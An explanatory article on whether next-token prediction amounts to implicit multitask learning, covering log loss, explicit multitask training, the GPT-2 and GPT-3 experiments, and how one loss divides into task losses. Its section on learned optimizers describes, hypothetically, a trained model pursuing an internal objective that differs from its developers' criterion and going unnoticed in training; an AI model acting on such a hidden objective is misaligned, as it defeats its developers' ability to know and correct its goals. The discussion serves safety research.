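# Language modeling as implicit multitask learning, and whether one loss yields many objectives

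## Next-token prediction, tasks and learned optimizers

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a stretch of text. Developers make one mostly by pretraining, in which they run a neural network over an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) so that it predicts each next piece of text slightly better. The same scoring rule applies to the whole collection, yet the resulting models can translate, summarize and write programs. Since 2019 many researchers have described this as implicit multitask learning, in which a model learns many tasks from text that happens to demonstrate them, with no task labels and no separate score for each task.

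Describing language modeling as multitask learning matters for AI safety because of another idea from 2019. Some theorists expect training on sufficiently varied tasks to favor models that run their own search, using a criterion that no developer chose. If pretraining on text amounts to training on countless tasks, it might also produce such models. Whether it would depends on what kind of variety text contains, and the word "task" is too vague to specify that.

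### The log loss

Models process text as tokens, which may be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or spaces. In next-token prediction, a developer trains the model to give high probability to the token that comes next. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a five-token sequence, which yields four exercises. The model predicts the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. The correct answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label the data.

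The score is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all N predictions:

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token | the tokens before it)

If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.25, its loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The training program then works out how a small change in each weight would alter the average loss, adjusts the weights to lower it, and repeats this over the rest of the text. Truth, helpfulness and skill affect the loss only insofar as they bear on which token came next.

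### Tasks, and training on several of them

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which popularized the multitask description, defines a task as a mapping from inputs to outputs, written p(output | input). For translation into French, the input is an English sentence and the mapping gives a probability to each possible French sentence. The same English sentence might instead need summarizing, so a system that handles many tasks has to take the task into account as well and model p(output | input, task).

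Researchers were training networks on several tasks long before they had large language models. The classic account is Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1997). In one of its experiments, a small network viewed a simulated road as a single strip of 32 pixels. The main task was to choose a steering direction. Caruana added eight more outputs, including the position of the road's left edge, the number of lanes and the brightness of the center line, and trained all nine together on the same images. Steering error was 16 percent lower than that of the best network trained only to steer. Networks that learn only to steer often ignore lane markings, which take up little of the image and are sometimes missing. A network that must also locate the markings develops internal features for them, which the steering output can use too.

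Multitask learning of this sort is explicit, because a designer chooses each task and provides its correct answers. Caruana's tasks usually share one set of inputs. Later work on language often gave each task its own dataset, so the designer chose both the datasets and the losses. Radford and colleagues counted 10 and 17 dataset-objective pairs in the two most ambitious efforts of the time.

In the current textbook form of multitask learning, as in the survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), each task has its own loss L₁, L₂, …, and one set of shared parameters has to do well on all of them. The simplest way to train such a model is to minimize a weighted sum, λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …, where the designer chooses each λ to set how much its task counts. When Caruana varied such weights in a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death, he got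 the lowest error when the extra tasks counted about as much as the main one.

Researchers disagree about whether the separate losses conflict. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, held that they usually do, and that minimizing a weighted sum is a valid shortcut only when the tasks do not compete. *Multi-task problems are not multi-objective* (2021) argues the opposite. Each loss applies to its own output, so a network with enough capacity could in principle minimize all of them at once. This reasoning does not cover a single prediction that must be both accurate and free of racial bias, because both criteria apply to the same output. The two positions are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because tasks can compete for capacity in a network of limited size, and a bigger network eases that competition. A bigger network does not help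 when two criteria require different answers to the same question.

### Learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the vocabulary for models that run their own search. It defines a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options, such as plans or outputs, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. A person did the searching earlier, when they considered possible designs and chose that one.

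Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible weight settings for a model that scores well on a criterion, called the base objective. In pretraining, the base objective is the log loss. The trained model may sometimes be an optimizer too, searching over options for those that score well on an internal criterion. Such a model is called a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, and its internal criterion is the mesa-objective. Elsewhere in machine learning, "learned optimizer" often means a network built to train other networks, a case Hubinger and colleagues set aside. Developers write only the base objective, so the mesa-objective is whatever internal criterion happened to produce good scores during training.

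People are the familiar example. Evolution selected organisms roughly for how many copies of their genes they left behind. In humans, this produced brains that plan for things like comfort, company and status. A couple who decide not to have children can plan competently for what they want and still do badly by evolution's criterion. Hubinger and colleagues presented this as an evocative analogy that would not survive close scrutiny. It also makes the theory look somewhat stronger than it is, because nobody doubts that people plan.

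Their artificial example shows how the mismatch could go unnoticed. An agent learns to find the door in training mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. We could tell which criterion the agent had learned, if any, only by testing it in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

Next-token training may well not have produced a learned optimizer. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training a model on the game need not produce a search. A language model could likewise reach a low log loss with a huge collection of rules of thumb. It is hard to tell whether a model is an optimizer or a collection of such rules. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, and that researchers could see little of what happens inside a neural network. In the last post of the blog series based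 on their paper, they called their work "still only speculative".

### Varied inputs, varied mappings, varied objectives

Training examples can vary in their inputs or in the mappings from input to output. When a model has to supply a good move in each of many chess positions, only the inputs vary, because one rule, playing good chess, leads from board to move every time. If draughts and Go are added, the mappings vary too, because the model needs more than one rule and has to work out from the context which one applies. A developer can still grade every answer in the same way, for instance by how much probability the model gave to the move that an expert went on to play.

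Objectives vary only when the grading changes. Suppose one trainer rewards a model for winning at chess and another rewards it for losing. The board, legal moves and possible results are the same, but the two trainers rank those results in opposite order.

Training text can record people with different aims, including people playing to lose, but the log loss applies the same criterion to the model's predictions of all of them. Suppose the text includes chess games that a father deliberately lost to his small daughter, along with a grandmaster's games. The model does well on the father's games by giving high probability to his bad moves, and on the grandmaster's by giving high probability to good ones. Under this loss, playing to lose is another mapping from a board and some clues about the player to a move. Whether a model could predict the father well without some internal counterpart of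 his aim is a separate, harder question.

Log loss and reward can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose that club players find the strong move in a certain position 70 percent of the time and otherwise all make the same blunder, and that each move is one token. Model A gives the two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Its average log loss is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61 nats, which is the lowest possible. Model B gives the strong move 0.95 and the blunder 0.05, and has a higher loss of about 0.93 nats. But if both models choose moves with the probabilities they assign, and the reward is 1 for the strong move and 0 for the blunder, Model B has the higher average reward, 0.95 compared with 0.70 for Model A.

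Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used nearly this pair of criteria in one experiment. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters by next-token prediction on games from the website Lichess, whose players ranged widely in strength. At that stage, the correct prediction was whatever move the player had made, even if it was a blunder. They then trained the models on examples in which lines of play were worked out before a move. Finally, they trained the models on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise, so a blunder earned no reward even if it was typical of human play.

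Explicit multitask learning can involve any of these kinds of variety. Caruana's nine road tasks are varied mappings, since each derives a different answer from the same strip of pixels. He came closer to varied objectives in the pneumonia work, where one network estimated the risk of death with two outputs. One was trained to rank patients by risk, and the other to minimize squared error on whether each patient lived or died. Adding the squared-error output reduced the ranking output's errors by 11 percent in picking out the safest tenth of patients, but made no significant difference in picking out the safest half. Each criterion still had its own output, so no single output had to satisfy both.

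A developer could deliberately blur the distinction between mappings and objectives by adding the word "win" or "lose" to the input and defining one reward that checks the game's result against that word. Formally, this gives a single objective with two mappings under it. But the developer still has to decide how each result scores under each instruction, and the model's reward depends on how its own games turn out. Next-token prediction requires no such decision, because the right answer is always the next token in the text.

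### Training after pretraining

The models people use in 2026 are trained further after pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly released models, describes the full sequence. Next-token prediction on 15.1 trillion tokens took most of the compute for the largest model. The team continued with the same loss on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, a program scores the outcome, and training makes successful behavior more likely. The team trained five separate specialists this way, in areas such as search and tool use, merged them into one model, and finished with training on demonstrations.

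Commercial developers disclose less but describe a similar process. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining, intended to produce an assistant with the values the company has set out for it.

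These later stages use explicit rewards, which could give a model varied objectives in the full sense. They also make it risky to infer the effects of pretraining from a finished model. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, a model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would solve puzzles after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves to which the model had given almost no probability, but it also reinforced some wrong moves. A goal or a habit of search in a finished model might therefore come from either stage, while the claim about implicit multitask learning concerns what pretraining alone supplies.

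Pretraining text is no longer only what people happened to write. *K2-Horizon* used roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text generated by the team's own programs, and its pretraining collection includes worked mathematics and examples of following instructions. A designer who adds such material is choosing tasks, much as Caruana did. The additions bring new inputs and new mappings, but the same log loss applies to them as to the rest of the text.

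## The GPT-2 argument and its experiments

In 2019, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI hoped to make it unnecessary to choose tasks by hand. They regarded the AI systems of the time as narrow experts that failed when the data or the task changed slightly, and they suspected that much of this came from training each system on one task in one domain. Multitask learning was the natural remedy, but it had brought only modest gains in language research.

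### Counting datasets and objectives

Radford and colleagues attributed the modest gains from multitask training to a shortage of tasks. A learning system usually needs hundreds or thousands of examples before it handles new ones well. When the goal is to handle new tasks, each pair of a dataset and an objective counts as one example. By this analogy, multitask training might need hundreds or thousands of pairs, far more than the 10 and 17 reached so far. Radford and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to keep building datasets and designing objectives on that scale.

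Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018), in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, reported the final results of the project that had supplied the 17. They too defined a task as a dataset paired with an objective function. They trained sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into numbers for other models to use, and compared them on nine tests of language understanding. An encoder with random weights averaged 68.2. The best encoder trained only on language modeling averaged 70.4, as did one trained on all the tasks at once. On separate test data the all-task encoder scored higher, 68.5 to 66.5, a small gain for more than a dozen extra tasks.

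### Putting the task into words

A model of p(output | input, task) needs the task specified in some form. Designers often gave the network a separate component for each task. McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, instead stated the task in English, recasting ten datasets as questions about a passage. For translation, the passage was an English sentence and the question was "What is the translation from English to German?" Other questions asked for a summary of a news story, a database query, or the person a pronoun referred to. One network learned all ten tasks with no task-specific components.

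The network kept the tasks separate. It produced German words only when translating into German, and it answered sentiment questions only with "positive" or "negative". When the researchers replaced those two words in the question with "happy" and "angry", its performance fell only slightly. But learning all the tasks together lowered its scores on some of them. Compared with networks of the same design that each learned one task, the joint network scored 16.1 instead of 25.5 on translation and 62.0 instead of 72.6 on database queries. It did better at extracting kinds of facts that were absent from its training, scoring 28.0 instead of 15.6.

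McCann and colleagues trained on all ten tasks with the same formula, −Σ ln p(answer token), the log loss on the answer alone. They evaluated the trained network with metrics that depended on the task, such as exact matches for sentiment and overlap with a human translation for German, but they did not use those metrics as the training loss. So the "10 (dataset, objective) pairs" that Radford and colleagues counted were ten mappings learned under one objective.

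### From labeled examples to web pages

When the task is written in words, a training example is a string of text, such as "translate to French", then an English sentence, then a French one. Supervised training scores the model only on the French sentence, while next-token prediction scores it on the whole string. Radford and colleagues argued that, in principle, the best possible predictor of the whole string is also the best possible translator. In preliminary experiments, sufficiently large language models learned tasks from text in this format, but much more slowly than models with explicit supervision.

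Web pages rarely come in such a tidy format, but people often demonstrate tasks on them. Two pages in the GPT-2 training data contain translations between French and English, although nobody wrote them to teach translation. One quotes a Canadian politician who wrote "Mentez mentez, il en restera toujours quelque chose", and adds "which translates as" before giving the English. A model with some French can assign the English words a higher probability than a model with none, so learning a little French lowers the log loss. The other page quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum".

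Radford and colleagues' "speculation" was that a language model with enough capacity would begin to infer which task a text demonstrates, and to perform it, because this would help it predict the text. They called this unsupervised multitask learning and ran experiments to test whether it happens.

Radford and colleagues began by counting pairs of datasets and objectives, but then switched to varying only the data. By their own method of counting, all of their web text under next-token prediction is one pair. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, credited the dataset's variety with making a simple goal contain demonstrations of many tasks.

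Whether the substitution is fair depends on what the missing pairs were supposed to contribute. Varied text could well give a system practice with more mappings, and the decathlon had already shown that one loss could cover ten of them. But more text does not give it practice at satisfying different criteria, because every page is scored with the same log loss.

### WebText and the four models

Most earlier language models were trained on one kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. Radford and colleagues wanted text that demonstrated tasks in as many domains as possible. Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages, was varied enough, but much of its text was unintelligible. Another group had got good results by using only the pages most similar to a particular test. Radford and colleagues rejected this approach because they did not want to assume in advance which tasks the model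 would be used for.

The GPT-2 researchers built their training dataset, WebText, by collecting every outside page linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma, a score that reflects other users' votes. After they removed duplicates and cleaned the text, the dataset had slightly more than 8 million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes. They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. Although no researcher chose the tasks, Reddit users' tastes affected which tasks the text demonstrated.

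The team trained four models on WebText, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and named the largest GPT-2. It then tested them without further training. To get GPT-2 to perform a task, the team wrote a context that a good answer would continue. The scores below for question answering, translation and summaries run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the output overlaps with what people wrote. The score for factual questions is the share of answers that match exactly.

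| Test | Context given to GPT-2 | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | The passage, the conversation so far, and "A:" | 55 F1 | About 89 for people |
| French to English | Example sentence pairs, then a new sentence | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired sentences |
| English to French | Example sentence pairs, then a new sentence | 5 BLEU | Slightly higher for word-by-word substitution |
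| Summaries of news stories | The story and "TL;DR:" | 21.4 ROUGE | 21.0 for three random sentences, 31.6 for the first three |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | Example questions and answers, then a new question | 4.1% correct | 30 to 50% for systems that look up documents |

### What the scores support

The summaries were poor, but they give some of the clearest support for the claim. "TL;DR" stands for "too long; didn't read", and people online often write it before a summary. When the researchers left it out, the score dropped by 6.4 points. The story and the weights were the same, so the cue alone moved GPT-2 from continuing the story toward summarizing it. This is the behavior that p(output | input, task) describes, and GPT-2 showed it without being trained on labeled summaries.

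GPT-2's summaries were only slightly better than three sentences picked at random from the story. The summaries often focused on the latter part of a story or got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

GPT-2's ability to translate surprised the researchers because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from WebText. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in it, one part in 4,000 and roughly 500 times less than earlier unsupervised translation systems had used. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 BLEU when translating French into English, beating several of those systems. It did badly in the other direction, and Radford and colleagues attributed the difference to its strong command of English. A model that recognizes a few French words and predicts English sentences well could earn some of that score, so 11.5 BLEU probably overstates how much French GPT-2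 had learned.

GPT-2's result on CoQA looked the most impressive, because it matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the more than 127,000 questions and answers those systems had trained on. But the researchers examined its answers and found signs of simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. A model that uses such shortcuts has learned some task from text, but perhaps not the task the test was meant to measure.

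On factual questions, GPT-2 seems to have given the right kind of answer more often than the correct answer. It named California as the largest US state by land mass, and Janet Yellen, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, as the person who appoints the chair. Its accuracy was 63 percent on the 1 percent of questions where it was most confident. According to a footnote, Alec Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions and got 17 right, or 14 under strict scoring.

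Copied answers do not explain GPT-2's CoQA score, because the test's questions and answers were released after the team stopped collecting links for WebText. About 15 percent of the test's news passages were in WebText, but this overlap raised the overall score by at most about one point.

OpenAI also announced record scores on seven of eight language-modeling datasets. These matter less for the claim about tasks, since most of them test the training task on text from a different source, which varies the inputs in the terms used earlier. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7 percent, 7 points above the previous record. The researchers got this score by comparing the probabilities GPT-2 assigned to each reading, so the model did not have to recognize that it was being given a question.

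A bigger gap in the evidence is that the experiments varied the size of the model but not the variety of the text. Larger models did better on all four kinds of task, as the argument predicts, but all four models learned from the same dataset, WebText. To find out whether variety was responsible, Radford and colleagues would have needed to train a model of the same size on an equal amount of narrower text. Their results show that next-token prediction on web text can give a model some ability at several tasks, but not how much the variety of the text contributes.

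### GPT-3 and the two loops

The GPT-2 scores no longer reflect what language models can do. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, using the same objective and nearly the same design. It scored 81.5 on CoQA without examples. With examples in the context, it reached 39.2 BLEU from French to English and answered 29.9 percent of Natural Questions correctly. Size accounts for only part of the gain in translation, since the team no longer filtered out other languages, which made up 7 percent of the training text.

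Brown and colleagues also recast the multitask claim by describing language modeling as meta-learning, or learning to learn, with two loops. In the outer loop, pretraining adjusts the weights over the whole collection of text and gives the model a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, which they called in-context learning, the model uses an instruction or a few examples within a single context to adapt to the task at hand, with its weights fixed. Pretraining could encourage this through text such as a web page that lists misspelled words with their corrections, because a model that picks up the pattern from the first few lines will predict the rest better.

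This version of the claim also addresses the shortage of tasks. People have to assemble collections of tasks for explicit multitask learning by hand, whereas Brown and colleagues thought that predicting text at a large enough scale offered a "natural" broad distribution of tasks. They left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or only recognized tasks it had already seen in training, and they chose the term "meta-learning" to cover both possibilities.

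In many meta-learning systems, a programmer writes both the outer and inner loops. For GPT-3, people wrote only the outer loop, and the inner loop is whatever the trained network does with its context. The multitask claim comes closest here to the theory of learned optimizers, and *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) calls this kind of inner loop "mesa-optimization". Hubinger and colleagues define the term more narrowly, so a network that adapts to examples qualifies only if it also performs an internal search.

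Brown and colleagues doubted that prediction would be enough, because their objective weights every token equally, regardless of which predictions matter more. They also wrote that it might be better to think of useful systems, such as virtual assistants, as taking goal-directed actions than as making predictions. They suggested, among other remedies, learning an objective from people and further training by reinforcement learning. Unlike training on more text, both of these would add a new criterion.

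### How implicit is the learning?

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, called the GPT-2 idea an influential hypothesis and questioned the word "implicit". Many websites consist of trivia questions followed by their answers, which are supervised training data for answering factual questions. The researchers suspected that material like this played a large role in language models' ability to handle new tasks.

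They then tested whether deliberate multitask training could produce the same ability. They took an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on a large amount of web text and trained it further on dozens of datasets that volunteers had rewritten as instructions and questions in varied wording. They kept four types of task out of this training, including deciding whether one sentence implies another. The resulting model, T0, did better on the excluded tasks than the same model without the extra training. It also matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, although GPT-3 was about 16 times larger.

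This experiment has a control that the GPT-2 experiments lacked, since it compares the same model with and without training on the varied tasks. It makes the hypothesis about pretraining more believable because it shows that training on a mixture of tasks can carry over to new ones, but it does not show that GPT-3 acquired its abilities this way. Sanh and colleagues also trained T0 to give high probability to the right answer on every dataset, so they again varied the mappings and the wording but not the objective.

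### From ten tasks to millions

By 2023 some theorists were using the multitask view as a starting assumption. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) traces the view to the GPT-2 paper and models pretraining text as depending on a hidden variable, the task. On that assumption, it proves that a simple language model can learn in context, because the examples in a prompt reveal which of the tasks the model already knows it should perform. Since the proof assumes that text has this structure, it is not evidence that real text does.

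The best-known recent version comes from *Intuitions on language models*, a talk the OpenAI researcher Jason Wei gave at The AI Conference in San Francisco in 2024. Wei called next-word prediction on large data "massively multi-task learning" and listed example tasks, ending the list with "millions more". Each example is a sentence with a likely and an unlikely next word. Predicting "Baku" rather than "London" after "The capital of Azerbaijan is" takes world knowledge, and predicting "bonita" rather than "hola" after "The word for 'pretty' in Spanish is" takes translation. Predicting that a reviewer who was on the edge of their seat will call the movie good takes sentiment analysis. In another example, Iroh has gone into the kitchen to make tea and Zuko is standing next to him, so the model has to infer that Zuko leaves the kitchen.

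Wei acknowledged that most of these tasks are less tidy. One example is a Wikipedia sentence saying that Biden married Neilia Hunter, a student. Predicting her name takes world knowledge, predicting the comma after it is just "comma prediction", and predicting "a" takes grammar. Wei labeled "student" as possibly impossible to predict. His blog post *Some intuitions about large language models* makes the same point and calls such tasks "odd".

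The word "task" changed meaning between 2019 and Wei's talk. For Radford and colleagues, a task was a mapping that someone could specify and test on many inputs, and the counts of 10 and 17 also required a dataset and an objective for each task. Wei could find a task in any single prediction by asking what knowledge would help with it, so two people labeling the same page could easily count different numbers of tasks. Because his millions and the earlier 10 and 17 count different things, comparing them doesn't show that text has made up the shortage. His figure vividly illustrates that predicting text well takes many kinds of knowledge, which is true whether or not a model sorts its predictions into tasks.

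Writers still use the vocabulary of metalearning in 2026, though not always with the same meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes both the training pipeline and in-context learning as "static" forms of metalearning, because examples in a prompt leave the weights unchanged. But it reverses Brown and colleagues' loops, treating the pretrained model as the inner loop and the examples in the prompt as guiding the outer one. So a writer who calls language modeling metalearning may not be claiming that the model has learned its own learning procedure.

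Other researchers now doubt that next-token prediction reliably teaches the tasks. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) argues that it mainly teaches a model which tokens tend to occur near each other. Training supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, so the model can often predict the next one from local patterns without learning the rule that produced the whole sequence. The paper proposes training the model to predict several future tokens at once, which changes the loss but not the training text.

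## How one loss divides into many task losses

Radford and colleagues counted tasks differently from Wei, but the log loss can be divided among tasks under either count. Once someone assigns each token in a text to a task, the average loss over the text equals a weighted sum of the losses on the separate tasks. This makes pretraining look much like Caruana's explicit multitask learning, though the two are less alike than the formula makes them seem.

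### The log loss as a weighted sum

Take a text of N tokens and assign each token to a task, so that the words of a French translation belong to translation and the answer to a trivia question belongs to trivia. Write ℓᵢ for the log loss on token i and N_t for the number of tokens in task t. Grouping the terms of the average by task gives:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ = Σ_t (N_t/N) × (average of ℓᵢ over the tokens of task t) = Σ_t w_t L_t

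Here L_t is the average log loss on the task's tokens, and w_t = N_t/N is the task's share of the text. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 900 tokens of fiction with an average loss of 3.0 nats, 80 tokens of code at 1.5 and 20 tokens of translation at 4.0. The overall loss is 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.08 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 4.0, or 2.9 nats. A token that draws on several tasks can count partly toward each, as long as the fractions add up to one.

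The gradient, which the training program uses to adjust the model's weights, is the sum of the tasks' separate gradients, weighted in the same way as their losses. Every training step therefore depends on all the tasks in the current batch of text.

The sum has the same form as the one in explicit multitask learning, except that the amount of each kind of text in the dataset determines the weights, instead of a designer choosing them. Every L_t is the log loss.

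### A minimum that the tasks share

Minimizing a sum usually means compromising between its parts. If one person likes a room at 18 degrees and another at 24, no thermostat setting is best for both. In a translation example, the loss on the French tokens is one part of the loss on the whole string. Radford and colleagues argued that the global minimum of the whole is also a global minimum of that part. If they were right, the best predictor of the whole example is also the best translator, and language modeling avoids this compromise.

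The reason is that a model gives a separate prediction for every context, as if each person had a separate room. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, writes the loss as a weighted sum over all the distinct contexts in the training text. One of his examples is "She is excellent at her role as a", which might precede "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother" with different frequencies. The loss on any such context has two parts:

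loss on a context = entropy of the next token + divergence of the prediction from the actual frequencies

The entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is, and no model can change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies and positive otherwise. In the earlier chess example, where players found the strong move 70 percent of the time, Model A's loss of 0.61 nats was all entropy, and Model B's extra 0.32 nats was divergence.

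So a model reaches the lowest possible loss by matching the frequencies in every context, and matching them in one context doesn't prevent it from matching them in another. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states as a proposition that the true distribution is the unique minimizer for every context that can occur. With unlimited capacity, the task weights don't affect the best predictions. Cutting French from 10 percent of the text to 1 percent, for example, wouldn't change the best predictions of French. As in the chess example, "best" refers only to the log loss, so the ideal predictor also gives common mistakes probabilities that match how often they occur.

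Radford and colleagues called their setting "slightly toy" and wrote that the problem becomes whether training can reach the minimum in practice. Their four models did not reach it. All of them still underfit WebText, and their loss on held-out text was still falling when the team stopped training.

### When a model can reach the minimum

Thrampoulidis worked out when a simplified model can reach the lower bound. The model represents each context by a fixed list of d numbers, called its embedding. Training adjusts only the decoder, which uses the embedding to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

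The training data must satisfy two conditions, which he calls compatibility and separability. Compatibility means that a single decoder can get the relative frequencies of next tokens right in all contexts at once. If "doctor" follows a context three times as often as "lawyer", its score there must be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Separability means that the decoder can be adjusted so that tokens that never follow a context, such as "run" after "her role as a", score below those that do. The adjustment must work in every context and keep the score differences between tokens that do occur the same.

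Softmax never gives a token zero probability, so a decoder with finite weights always stays slightly above the bound. If both conditions hold, the decoder can get arbitrarily close to the bound by making its weights larger in the right direction. Both conditions are guaranteed to hold when d is greater than the number of distinct contexts and the embeddings are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

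Real language models do not come close to meeting the condition for that guarantee. The largest GPT-2 model has embeddings of 1,600 numbers, while WebText has more than 8 million documents, each with many contexts. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a real network also learns its embeddings, so it could still reach the lower bound. But reaching it on the training text might not be desirable. Most long contexts occur only once in a dataset, so a model that matched their frequencies perfectly would recite the text. The shared-minimum argument is useful only if "frequencies" means those of the wider body of text from which the dataset comes.

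The size of the embedding also limits how precisely a model can match those frequencies. The smallest GPT-2 model has embeddings of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Saunshi and colleagues proved that, for a fixed set of token vectors, the best model of this kind is guaranteed to match only certain weighted sums of the true probabilities, one for each number in the embedding. This GPT-2 model would match 768 sums, but the individual probabilities could still be wrong.

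### What limited capacity changes

When a model cannot match every context, each task's weight in the average loss affects which errors it makes. French made up only about 0.025 percent of WebText. If a model learned enough French to cut its loss on French text by 0.4 nats per byte, its average loss would fall by only 0.00025 × 0.4 = 0.0001 nats per byte. An improvement of 0.001 nats per byte on a tenth of the text would lower the average by the same amount. If the model has capacity for only one of these changes, and the small improvement uses less of it, minimizing the log loss favors the small improvement over learning French.

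In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found this effect by training models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the facts about 320,000 people when the biographies made up 25 percent of its training text or less. Above roughly 30 percent, its accuracy rose steadily. At 20 percent, accuracy stayed near zero even after training long enough for the model to see each biography about 3,000 times.

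Gu and colleagues compare a well-trained model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes whatever adds the most value for the space it occupies. A fact is worth storing only if it lowers the loss more than using the same capacity for web text would. Bigger models have already captured the most valuable patterns in web text, so rarer facts become worth storing. The theory predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model stores a fact falls as 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's capacity and α describes how fast the loss on web text falls with size. From the web-text losses, they predicted an exponent of 1.283, and their biography experiments gave 1.152. With the measured exponent, doubling a model's size cuts the required frequency by slightly more than half.

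They also saw a threshold when the rare material was a procedure for calculating the slope between two points, so the effect is not limited to memorizing facts.

The share w_t of a whole task is only a rough guide to whether a model will learn it. GPT-2 picked up some French from a far smaller share of its text than the biographies had. The biographies contain over a million unrelated facts, each rare, whereas a few common French words recur constantly. French also shares names, cognates and subject matter with English, but the theory assumes that the two kinds of text have no information in common. Gu and colleagues found that throwing away half of the biographies at random could help, because each remaining one then appeared more often. In one set of experiments with a larger model, this raised accuracy from near zero to 37 percent.

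A low average loss can therefore hide failure on a rare task. Saunshi and colleagues point out that if a task makes up 0.001 of the text, a model's error on it could be 1,000 times its average error, with no error anywhere else. They also proved a limit on the damage for classification tasks that a model can solve by completing a sentence, such as judging a movie review by whether "good" or "boring" is likelier to come next:

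loss on the task ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

Here τ is the loss a simple classifier would have if it used the true next-word probabilities, and B limits how heavily the classifier can weight any one word. The model's excess log loss is ε, and γ is roughly the task's share of the text. A task that is 100 times rarer can have an error term 10 times as large. This is a worst case, and they expect real errors to be more evenly spread. They classified the sentiment of movie-review sentences with 82.6 percent accuracy using GPT-2's probabilities for about 30 relevant words.

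Tasks can also interfere with each other during training, even if their best answers are compatible. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tracked the loss on individual tokens in models of 14 million to 472 million parameters. Early in training, progress slowed abruptly because improvements on some tokens increasingly came with setbacks on others. On a scale from 0, where all the changes go in the same direction, to 1, where they cancel completely, this interference rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself made overall progress ten times slower. At 0.95, about 52.5 of every 100 units of change in the tokens' losses are improvements and 47.5 are setbacks.

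Some of this interference arises because different words can follow the same context, not because tasks compete. After "She is excellent at her role as a", raising the probability of "doctor" increases the loss wherever the next word is "lawyer", even in a model with unlimited capacity. But Mircea and colleagues found less interference in larger models after the slowdown, which suggests that limited capacity accounts for part of it.

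### Fixed weights and chosen trade-offs

When tasks do compete, somebody or something has to settle how much a gain on one is worth in losses on another. Consider two models trained on WebText:

| | Loss on French | Loss on everything else | Average with French at 0.025% | Average with French at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.4 | 0.8000 | 0.80015 | 0.8060 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 0.8002 | 0.80025 | 0.8022 |

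Model B is much better than Model A at French and very slightly worse at everything else. Model A has the lower log loss on WebText, but Model B would have the lower loss if French made up 1 percent of the text. The share of French in the dataset determines how much French counts toward the loss, so nobody has to choose that weight separately. A developer who wants French to count for more can add more French text.

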